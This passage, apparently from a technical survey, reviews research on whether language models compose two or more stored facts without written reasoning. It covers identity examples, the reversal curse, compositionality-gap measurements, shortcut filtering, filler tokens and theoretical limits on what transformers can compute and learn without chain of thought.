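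The identity example also forces the birthplace token to shift scores strongly from people to cities, because "Hay" has to produce Hay while "Hay birthplace" has to produce Showing. If scores are scaled so that every training answer leads the wrong answers by at least 1, this shift is at least 2. After "Russ spouse", Hay leads Showing by 1, so adding "birthplace" puts Showing ahead by at least 1.

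Lin and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that, with identity examples and enough entities, the right answer ranks first on every two-hop question. The proof of Theorem 2 shows that without identity examples, the bridge outranks the answer, so the model would give Hay as the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Both theorems describe the solution that training approaches in the long run. They cover only one relation for each hop and assume a technical condition that makes the solution unique.

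### Deeper networks and real facts

To look for the mismatch between outputs and inputs in GPT-2, Lin and colleagues ran the equivalent of "Russ spouse" through the network, copied its internal vectors at the last position and inserted them in place of Hay in "Hay birthplace". Without identity examples, the network never produced the right answer when the bridge had not appeared in any two-hop example.

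The researchers then added identity examples to the training data of several kinds of transformer. Twelve-layer networks in the styles of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all the two-hop questions when the first hop had one relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number rose to nine. The accuracy of standard GPT-2 and the one-layer model fell together, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that deep networks also tend to learn a shortcut from A to C.

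A direct association should become less useful with more relations. If the questions cover Russ's spouse, boss, teacher and six other people, a link from his name alone supports all nine answers. Similar curves are still indirect evidence, because a network that looks up the bridge might also make more mistakes on a harder task.

The networks don't seem to learn a general rule that outputs and inputs match. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share left intact. Identity examples for half the bridge entities apparently did little to improve accuracy on the other half.

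The one-layer model also failed to link the first entity to the fourth in three-hop questions when trained only on single facts and identity examples. It made this link only after training on two-hop examples as well.

Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights preserved more of GPT-2's accuracy when there were many relations. The internal vectors for "Russ spouse" also moved closer to those for "Hay", which might allow a genuine second lookup. Part of the evidence for this alignment is a two-dimensional plot of a few samples, which can distort distances.

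Lin and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in pretrained language models, which they fine-tuned on single facts about the real world. They tested the models on two-hop prompts with the first relation left out. For example, a prompt might name a novel and continue "was born in the city of", without mentioning the author. When fine-tuning led a model to answer a two-hop question correctly, it also raised the probability of that answer given the shortened prompt. For questions the model still got wrong, fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer only slightly.

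This is consistent with a direct link from the novel to the city, but it doesn't establish one. A birthplace implies a person, and the person most obviously connected with a novel is its author, so a model could fill in the author internally and then look up the birthplace.

The researchers also suggest that ordinary pretraining already supplies something like identity examples, because checkpoints of OLMo 2 could reliably repeat the names of bridge entities. But the ability to repeat a name can't be sufficient, because Llama 3 can surely repeat "Hay" when asked, and it still couldn't directly give the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

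### Two-hop questions as analogies

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) explains the effect of identity examples as a form of analogy. If a model learns that two entities share one property, it may represent them with similar internal features. What it learns about one can then carry over to the other.

Xu and colleagues start with two different entities, such as a chair and a sofa. The model learns that both are for resting and that a sofa is furniture, and is then tested on whether a chair is furniture too. For a two-hop question, they replace the sofa with the bridge entity, Hay. Russ and Hay share a property because both lead to the answer "Hay", Russ through the fact about his spouse and Hay through the identity example. Since Hay also leads to Showing, Russ does too.

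Early in training, the two sentences with the answer "Hay" push the internal features of Russ and Hay toward the output weights for "Hay", so the features become nearly parallel. When a later layer learns to map Hay's features to Showing, the same mapping works for Russ. Without identity examples, Russ and Hay share no answer, and their features stay nearly orthogonal.

Two theorems make this precise for N chains like the one from Russ to Showing. With identity examples (Theorem 4), the model reaches an error rate of 0 on the two-hop test. Without them (Theorem 5), the error rate stays at 1 − 1/N throughout training, which is what guessing among N answers would give. Xu and colleagues call identity examples necessary for this reason, and they restrict the claim to their stylised setting, which has these assumptions:

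- The model has a single attention layer followed by a linear layer.
- The token embeddings are random, exactly orthogonal and of length 1.
- There are many embedding dimensions, and the starting weights and learning rate are small.
- Training first adjusts only the attention layer and then only the linear layer.
- For the positive result, the data repeat the first-hop facts and identity examples more often than the second-hop facts.
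- The test question contains the entity and the second relation but not the first relation.

The last assumption makes the theorem weaker than it sounds. For Russ, the test question would be "Russ birthplace", and Xu and colleagues would count Showing as correct, even though Showing is where Hay was born. The theorem shows that Russ takes on Hay's properties, but not that the model can work out which person the question is about.

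Identity examples aren't necessary for composition in general, because ordinary transformers can learn to compose facts from suitable two-hop examples. The claim that they are necessary is based on a comparison between two training sets, both without two-hop examples.

The experiments relax some of the assumptions. Xu and colleagues trained all layers of GPT-2 together, as is usual. When the training data included identity examples, the model answered 99.7% of the two-hop questions, and the average cosine similarity between the features of the first entity and the bridge was 0.96. Without identity examples, it answered none of the questions, and the average similarity was 0.02.

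The order of training also matters. For analogies, Xu and colleagues prove that the model succeeds if it learns the similarity first and the additional property later. It fails if it learns that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture before it learns that a sofa is for resting. If this carries over to two-hop questions, adding identity examples after a model has learned both facts would be too late. Pretrained models showed a weaker version of the effect. Qwen-3-8B scored 75% when it learned the additional property last and 34% when it learned the similarity last.

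### The block that stays empty

For the reversal curse, Ma and colleagues analyze a one-layer transformer that also adds scores from the entity and the relation. Their explanation uses the margin, which is the lead of the right answer's logit over that of a wrong answer. Once a model has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its weights larger. What matters is therefore the direction in which the weights grow. With separate output and value matrices, whose product is W, this direction tends toward a solution of the problem

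minimize ‖W‖*, with a margin of at least 1 over every wrong answer in training,

where ‖W‖* is the nuclear norm. Researchers call this a maximum-margin solution, because it gives the largest margin for weights of a given size.

Suppose Ann is Ben's parent and Dan is Eve's parent, and the model trains only on "Ann → Ben" and "Dan → Eve". The proof gives the exact solution. Every entry in the table is multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions, so the required margin is 12.

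| Input | Ann | Dan | Ben | Eve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ann | −1 | −1 | 7 | −5 |
| Dan | −1 | −1 | −5 | 7 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| → | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the rows for Ann and → gives Ben a score of 9 and every other name −3, as required. The upper right block, from parents to children, contains the two facts. The block from children to parents would have to contain the reverse facts, but all its entries are zero.

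The model never trains on ←. Ma and colleagues set its embedding to the negative of the embedding for →, so ← gives scores of 2 to Ann and Dan and −2 to Ben and Eve. They regard this as an idealized version of what a model learns about opposite relations in pretraining. After "Ben ←", Ann and Dan both score 2, so the scores show that the answer is a parent but not which one. Theorem 3.3 proves that, for two or more pairs, the right parent has a margin of exactly zero over the other parents.

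Now add the four identity examples, which map each name to itself. Ma and colleagues give their relation token an embedding of zero, so only the row for the name counts. The proof includes a matrix that satisfies all the training requirements. For two pairs, it has these entries, this time without the factor of 12:

| Input | Ann | Dan | Ben | Eve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
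| Dan | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eve | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| → | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Ben's row now has a higher value for Ann than for Dan. After "Ben ←", Ann scores 1, Dan and Ben score 0, and Eve scores −1, so the model outputs the right parent. Theorem 3.4 proves that the right answer also has a positive margin in the solution with the smallest norm, though the proof doesn't show that this matrix is that solution.

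The reason is much the same as for Russ and Hay. Ann's row has to support both Ann and Ben, while Ben's row has to support Ben. If x is how strongly Ben's row supports Ann, the main part of the nuclear norm depends on a small matrix with rows (1, 1) and (x, 1). The nuclear norm of this matrix is about 2.24 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so filling in the reverse link lowers the norm.

In this theory, nobody is both a parent and a child, so ← only has to select the group of parents. If Ben had a child, his row would support both that child and Ann, and the model would need another way to tell them apart.

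### Husbands and wives in a pretrained model

In the one-layer model, ten pairs and their identity examples were enough for perfect reversal. To test a pretrained model, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion weights, on 100 couples made by pairing real first names at random. When the identity examples took the obvious form, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts, and about 60% of its answers were of the form "The wife of Bob is Bob".

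The researchers got better results by rewording the data:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

They repeated the first sentence six times for every use of the others. The model then gave the right name about half the time when asked for the wife of Bob. Accuracy was similar for parents and children. It was close to zero after training on forward facts alone.

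The new wording also turns reversal into an analogy. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share the name Bob, and the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so Bob's wife should also be Alice. In the one-layer theory, the two versions of the data are equivalent under suitable embeddings, but they clearly weren't equivalent for Llama.

The reworded sentence teaches the model more than a plain identity example does. It trains the model to produce Alice's name after the word "wife", as the reverse question requires. If the network represents "Alice's husband" internally as Bob, the sentence also trains the link from Bob to Alice. This is consistent with the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that reversal requires training with the source entity as a prediction target, although no sentence gives Bob's name and has the model predict Alice's.

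The result was also sensitive to name length and weight decay. Accuracy was nearly 100% with one-token names but about 10% with three-token names. It also varied with weight decay, from 12% at 0.15 to 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Ma and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay, and if they used the test questions to choose them, the headline figure is somewhat too high. Even so, it is well above the 1% or so expected from guessing among 100 names.

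### Whether this is inference

These successes can arguably be called inference. Unlike a model that has read Yoko Ono's name next to *Imagine*, these models reach the answer to a test question only because they have learned the facts that imply it. The answer itself is never stated in the training data.

In the one-layer model, training joins the facts in advance, so the network answers without retrieving the intermediate entity, Hay. This is a shortcut learned from the facts about Hay, not latent composition. The reversal matrix likewise has separate entries for Ann to Ben and Ben to Ann. Training with identity examples fills both entries but doesn't merge them.

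The process can also produce conclusions that don't follow. Based on experiments with five language models, Huang and colleagues argue that the same tendency to associate concepts produces both correct generalizations and hallucinations, depending on whether the concepts are causally related. Living in Paris is a good reason to expect someone to speak French. But a model that gives the spouses Russ and Hay similar features may also infer that one was born in Showing because the other was, even though marriage is poor evidence of a shared birthplace.

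A fairer test of composition would therefore give Russ a birthplace too, say Leeds. The model would have to answer Leeds for Russ and Showing for his spouse. The additive one-layer model can't do this in general, because the two questions differ only by the word "spouse". That word's row would have to favor Showing over Leeds for Russ, but Leeds over Showing for someone born in Showing with a spouse from Leeds. A deeper network that first retrieved the spouse, Hay, could answer both questions correctly. No one appears to have published a test of this kind on networks trained with identity examples.

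## Composing well-known facts without written reasoning

Well-known facts should be the easiest for a large language model to compose, because they appear in many contexts in its training data. They also make composition hard to test, because the training data may already contain the answer.

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both facts:

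gap = two-hop questions answered wrongly / all two-hop questions, counting only questions for which the model knows both facts.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test of 20 chains, such as Hamlet to Denmark to Copenhagen. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions, a gap of 40%. With a different wording it got 14 right, and the gap fell to 30%. Two other small models also composed only about half of the chains. A typical mistake was to answer with the bridge, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Lin and colleagues' theory predicts the same mistake in a model trained without identity examples.

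In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in larger models. Their four tasks included naming the capital of the country a park is in and the year a book's author was born. Some of the models could write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Written reasoning | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | No | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | No | 39 |
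| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | No | 74 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | No | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 31 |
| GPT-4o | No | 49 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 18 |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size, and Llama 3's gap didn't shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion weights. The prompts may have widened the gap somewhat. Each gave ten examples of an input and its answer, followed by a new input, without stating the question. A model could therefore fail because it hadn't worked out what the examples had in common. This may also be why some of the gap remained in models that could reason in writing.

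### Right answers without the bridge

Shortcuts, by contrast, make the gap look smaller. One of the 20 chains goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. A model can answer "Paris" without knowing anything about France, because the tower is in Paris and many texts mention the two together. A model can also guess a common answer for that type of question without using the first entity.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues looked for shortcuts by removing parts of the question. Their dataset has 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", they also gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of *Imagine* is". If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model.

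This filter removed between 10% and 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The share of correct answers that came from shortcuts is probably higher than that, because a model that can't answer the full question will rarely answer a shortened one. The filter may also remove some cases of real composition, since a model given "The spouse of *Imagine*" could work out internally that the question must be about the performer.

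Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, looked at the training text instead. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but Johansson's name appears next to "United States" many times in training text, so a model could answer without using the year. To build their test, SOCRATES, the researchers excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training, and removed others that a model could guess. By their criteria, about 85% of the questions that Press and colleagues had used were prone to shortcuts.

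Developers rarely publish their training text, so the researchers searched public collections of text instead. Their filter can therefore miss some associations, but it doesn't depend on how a model responds to a shortened question.

On the remaining questions, Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured how often a model that knew both facts gave the right two-hop answer. This rate is one minus the compositionality gap. The best models reached about 80% when the bridge was a country, but only 5% or 6% when it was a year. They did much better on the hard questions when they could write out their reasoning.

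A single figure for the gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Small transformers can compose two facts only if their training has used the second fact as a second hop, and the difference between countries and years also fits this pattern. People often refer to a country indirectly, as in "the capital of her home country", but they seldom write about the host of the Olympics "in the year she was born". This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it.

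### Finding Lennon before Yoko Ono

If a model composes two facts internally, it should compute the bridge before the answer. Biran and colleagues tested this in six models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, using a method called Patchscopes. They took an internal vector from the model's processing of the two-hop question and copied it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the vector represents. If the output described John Lennon, they counted the bridge as present at the layer and position the vector came from.

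The bridge usually appeared first, at the last word of "the performer of *Imagine*", and the answer appeared later, at the end of the whole question. Among questions that a 40-layer Llama 2 model answered correctly, the bridge appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17. Information about the bridge passed between the two positions mainly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues found the same order of events in a small transformer trained on artificial facts.

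The models also found the bridge in many of the questions they got wrong. In one Pythia model, it was readable in 78% of the failures and 75% of the successes. Biran and colleagues suggest that failures occur because the model finds the bridge so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs next. The results only partly support this, because the bridge appeared at a later layer on average in failed questions in four of the six models, but at a slightly earlier one in the other two.

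Stronger evidence comes from an intervention the researchers call back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and let the model continue from there, so that it could use its lower layers a second time, much as a looped transformer does. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

These percentages are upper limits, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if moving a vector from any later layer to any earlier one worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs of layers, and a model with 80 layers has 3,160, so some of the corrections may be luck. The researchers also note that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. Even so, the result shows that a model can often reach the right answer from a vector it has already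 computed.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar route in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. To trace how it did this, the researchers replaced parts of the network with an approximation made of more interpretable units, called features. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make Austin a more likely answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento.

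The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both the bridge and a shortcut. A test that sorts answers into composed and memorized ones would miss this mixture. The example doesn't show how common either route is, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether successive hops correspond to successive layers, and reports that models can sometimes recall the knowledge for a later hop directly. Such direct recall would weaken the case that a readable bridge entity is needed to reach the answer.

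### Tasks that skip the middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters and found that it appears to compute the intermediate answer for some tasks but not others. When the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer. When the task was to go from a film to its director's birth year, the logit lens never revealed the director's name, even when the model answered correctly.

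In 82% of examples, the signal for the intermediate step was either very weak or strong. Whether the model recalled the answer directly or composed it had little to do with accuracy, which suggests that direct recall can work as well as composition on facts a model has learned.

The researchers then asked which tasks a model could solve by adding one fixed vector:

output vector of the answer ≈ input vector of the question entity + b

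Here b is the same for every example of a task. If the approximation is good, the model can get from the entity to the answer by a simple shift, without the bridge. The researchers estimated b from 100 examples per task and tested it on the others. The signal for the bridge was weaker in tasks where the approximation was better, and this relation explained about 65% of the variation between tasks. Only 12 tasks had enough correct answers to include, but the researchers found a similar relation in several other models.

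This makes direct recall more than a list of memorized pairs, since the same shift can work for many entities. It still isn't latent composition as defined here, because the model doesn't use the bridge. But the missing signal is weaker evidence, since the logit lens can fail to detect a bridge stored in a form unlike the model's output. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a version of Patchscopes and with interventions on the internal vectors, so the difference between tasks probably isn't just an artifact of one method.

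### Questions joined by numbers

Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested more recent models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*. To limit shortcuts, he joined unrelated facts through numbers. For example, the model must name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon, and radon is not an obvious guess. The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were correct.

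| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Accuracy was near chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4's two-hop score is close to the scores of the best 2024 models when the bridge was a year. Gemini 3 Pro's score suggests that models have since become much better at composing facts through numbers, although the two tests used different questions.

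Greenblatt cautions that the Gemini figures count as direct answers only if he succeeded in suppressing the model's reasoning. On the three-hop questions, the model also had help from extra tokens with no content. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Gemini got 18% of these questions right without the extra tokens.

Accuracy seems to fall faster as chains get longer. Gemini's three-hop score was a little over half its two-hop score. If a fourth hop had reduced accuracy by the same proportion, the model would have answered about 19% of four-hop questions correctly, but its actual score was near chance.

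*ImplicitHop* (2026) shows a similar decline in DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. Its questions use Wikidata facts that the models knew. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

When the prompt supplied the facts, the same models could follow longer chains. The researchers gave the entities invented names and mixed the relevant chain with 16 others that used the same relations. All the models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the others did no better than chance. The models can therefore combine several facts without writing the intermediate entities, and much of their difficulty with two-hop questions must come from retrieving stored facts in sequence.

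Using real names in the prompt raised six-hop accuracy to between 36% and 71%. The models may have combined the prompt with facts they remembered, which this condition in *ImplicitHop* is meant to allow. But real names also make shortcuts possible again, since a model may already associate the first entity with the answer and not with the ends of the other 16 chains.

The latest models can probably handle more hops from memory. In informal tests where some of the facts were fairly obscure, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, managed roughly four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The near-chance scores on four-hop questions therefore reflect the limits of earlier models rather than a fixed limit on direct answers.

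### What filler tokens add

A 300-token counting sequence between the question and the answer helped Gemini. Researchers call such text filler because it contains no information about the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash also benefited from filler in an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. Earlier commercial models showed no benefit when researchers replaced their reasoning with rows of periods.

Brauer and colleagues studied the effect in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In the two-hop task, the model had to give, for example, the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. In another task, it had to add two known numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. A third task gave the model a chain of equations, so it required no recall. Accuracy rose with the length of the filler up to a point, then leveled off or fell. The table gives scores near the peak,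 in percent.

| Task | Model | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Last letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Last letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help at all, as we would expect if the model uses those positions to work on the question. Filler doesn't help all large models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

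To check whether the models used what they had computed at the filler positions, the researchers took pairs of questions that asked for different facts plus the same number. They replaced one question's stored attention data at the filler positions with the other's. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The filler positions therefore affect the result, but the model also uses other information about the question.

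Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but no more layers in sequence. Writing out the intermediate answer lets the model's early layers use a result from its late layers, which filler tokens can't do.

The internal evidence is consistent with this. On the equations, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers with and without filler, but were spread over more positions with filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The extra positions may let the model attempt a lookup several times or keep intermediate values apart, but the experiment doesn't show which explains the improvement.

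Repeating the question also gives a model more positions, with mixed results. *Think Fast* (2026) found that one repeat raised GPT-4o's score on a test of multi-hop lookups by 5.5 points, while further repeats brought no clear gain. On a test of causal reasoning, 50 repeats raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 20 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score by 8.5 points.

### Two facts at once

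Adding two atomic numbers requires two facts, but it isn't a two-hop question because the model doesn't need one fact to find the other. It can recall tungsten's number, 74, and carbon's number, 6, in parallel, in the same layers, then add them to get 80. The question about Tesla requires serial recall because the model can't look up the element until it has found his age, so the second fact must be available in a later layer.

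DeepSeek V3 got only 21% of the sums right without filler, compared with 61% on the two-hop letter task, although the distinction might suggest that sums should be easier. The tasks are too different for this result to count against it. There are only 26 possible letters, and a model that knows a city's name may have little trouble finding its last letter. A sum has many more possible values, and the model has to calculate it exactly. Even with just one fact to recall, DeepSeek gave the right sum only 54% of the time.

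The internal vectors show more directly where the sums go wrong. Brauer and colleagues looked for the two facts and their total in these vectors while DeepSeek processed ten filler dots. The first fact was easiest to read in the early filler positions and the second a little later. In correct answers, the total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In wrong answers, both facts were still readable but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

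A failed two-hop question is harder to diagnose than a failed sum. Once a model has recalled both facts in a sum, only the addition is left, but a model that has found the bridge in a two-hop question still has to recall the second fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which models found the right bridge but the higher layers often didn't use it. A readable bridge isn't enough to tell whether the later layers lack the second fact or hold it in a form that the bridge's vector can't retrieve.

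## Which tasks need chain of thought

Gemini 3 Pro can answer many two-hop questions without chain of thought, though it often makes mistakes. The one-layer transformer that Zhu and colleagues analyze can't answer "Ann ⇒" correctly at all. Someone could say that both models need chain of thought, but "need" can mean at least three things:

- Expressivity: no setting of the weights would give the right answer directly.
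- Learnability: suitable weights exist, but ordinary training on the available data doesn't find them.
- Reliability: the trained model can answer directly, but it is right less often than when it writes out the steps.

The remedy depends on which of these applies. A limit on expressivity requires a different network, while a limit on learnability requires different data or a different training method. A gap in reliability may shrink as models improve.

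### What a single pass can compute

A transformer can do many calculations at once, but its number of layers limits how many it can do one after another. To study which problems this limit rules out, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. These circuits may also use MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1.

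*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier results showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. A prompt might describe a long series of shuffles of five cups and ask where each cup ends up. Li and colleagues note that this kind of problem is widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it directly for series of every length.

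*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar limit for arithmetic expressions with brackets. (This is a different Feng from the one behind the John Doe experiments.) The numbers are integers modulo a prime, so each is a single token. If a transformer's depth is fixed and its width grows only polynomially with the length of the expression, some expressions are too long for it to evaluate directly. The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which most theorists believe.

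A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out its work. At each step it carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. In experiments on arithmetic, linear equations and two other problems, models that didn't write out steps mostly had accuracy below 60%, while models trained on enough worked solutions learned to solve the problems.

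Each written token lets the calculations continue from the bottom of the network. Li and colleagues prove that T written steps are enough to compute any circuit with T gates. In effect, the model can write down the value of one gate at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
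|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Includes any finite-state machine, such as one that tracks the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results in the last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a very short chain of thought may add little computing power.

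These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they are less restrictive in practice than they sound. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a network can combine neighboring shuffles in pairs and repeat this with the results, which would take only ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles. Balesni and colleagues say it isn't clear how much such limits matter for frontier models with more than a hundred transformer blocks.

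A two-hop question is well within the limits, since it requires two lookups however many facts the model knows. As part of their proof, Feng and colleagues show that a feed-forward network can act as a lookup table. Someone could therefore set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand to find the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*:

1. In the first layer, attention brings "*Imagine*" and "performer" together at one position.
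2. The first feed-forward network looks up this pair and produces John Lennon.
3. In the second layer, attention adds "spouse".
4. The second feed-forward network looks up Lennon and "spouse" and produces Yoko Ono.

More facts would require larger tables but no more layers. Small transformers that learned to compose facts through grokking developed a similar solution. So if a deep transformer needs chain of thought for two-hop questions, it must be because answering them directly is hard to learn or unreliable.

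### What training can find

*Why Think Step by Step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) links the value of written steps to how training data groups related variables. The researchers trained transformers on samples from networks of linked variables. Each sample contained only a few variables that were close together in the network. They then tested how well the models could estimate one variable's dependence on a distant one that had never appeared with it. The models gave better estimates when they first generated the variables in between, but only if the training samples had this local structure.

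The same account fits the example of Ann, Ben and Cat. Each training sentence covers one link, and the model can write out one link and then the next even though no sentence covers both. The account explains why written steps have an advantage, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to answer directly.

Abbe and colleagues (2024) study a harder kind of problem in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They define a task's globality degree as the number of input tokens a model must consider together to get any useful information about the answer. In one of their tasks, the prompt lists links that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model has to say whether two points are on the same loop. A few links look much the same in both cases, so a model that considers only a few at a time gets almost no indication that it is improving. They argue that ordinary transformers can't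 learn such tasks efficiently. Well-chosen written steps can make efficient learning possible, because each step then depends on only a few tokens.

This barrier doesn't explain the failure on "Ann ⇒". The question has only two tokens, which together determine the answer. The task is difficult because the model has to find the necessary facts in its weights, not because it has to combine many parts of the prompt.

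*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves how much intermediate steps can help training. Each input is a list of d bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, but the model isn't told which k. If 8 of 16 bits matter, there are 12,870 possible sets of bits.

Knowing only seven of the eight bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the missing bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A model therefore can't improve its predictions gradually by finding one relevant bit after another. Different subsets also produce almost identical gradients, and the differences shrink exponentially as d grows. Kim and Suzuki extend a result by Wies and colleagues to prove that tiny errors in the gradients can hide these differences, so that a training method has almost no chance of success within a polynomial number of updates.

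The problem becomes easy if training also supplies the intermediate products. Suppose the answer is the product of bits 1, 4, 6 and 7. The steps are then:

x₁ × x₄ = a

x₆ × x₇ = b

a × b = answer

A problem with k relevant bits takes k − 1 such steps, each involving only two values. The first step in the 16-bit problem has only 120 possible pairs. When training provides the correct value of every step, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single gradient update.

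The comparison somewhat favors chain of thought. The feed-forward part of the model can already multiply two values, so training only has to find the right positions. The intermediate values also reveal a lot about which bits matter. When Kim and Suzuki don't supply the correct values during generation, they need additional data that lets the model check its own steps.

The negative result also applies only to methods that learn from gradients averaged over the data, and it allows worst-case errors in those gradients. Kim and Suzuki acknowledge that neural networks can learn parity in polynomial time under other training arrangements. Their theorems show that training on intermediate steps can make a task vastly easier to learn, but not that every network needs those steps to learn it.

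### The argument from separate links

The case for chain of thought that Zhu and colleagues derive from training can be laid out in four statements:

1. The training text never mentions Ann and Cat together.
2. Separate training on "Ann → Ben" and "Ben → Cat" creates no link from Ann to Cat.
3. Writing "Ben" supplies the missing step.
4. Questions like "Ann ⇒" therefore need written steps.

Well-known facts have often appeared together in training text, so tests of two-hop recall have to guard against shortcuts. But there are far more pairs of facts than any text could combine, and a newly learned fact can't have appeared alongside many others.

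The claim that separate training creates no link has been proved only for one simplified model. The best evidence against extending it to other models is that adding identity examples to the training data can create a direct link from Russ to Showing. The outcome therefore depends on what else is in the data. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned language models on separate facts without identity examples and found no sign of such a link.

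Writing "Ben" usually supplies the missing information, but the model must have learned to write this step, which Llama 3 did partly from worked examples. The model can also write "Ben" only if it learned the link in the direction this step requires.

The conclusion also assumes that a network without a link from Ann to Cat cannot get from one to the other directly in some other way. This holds for the one-layer transformer, which can look up only one row of scores, but not for every model. Llama 3 sometimes combined a new fact about Nadia with an old one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an internal intermediate step between Dallas and Austin.

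Even with these objections, an ordinary transformer that has learned both links only as isolated facts will probably have to write the bridge entity to combine them. This is a limit on what the model learns from its training data, and adding two-hop examples that use the second link can remove it.

### Five tasks compared

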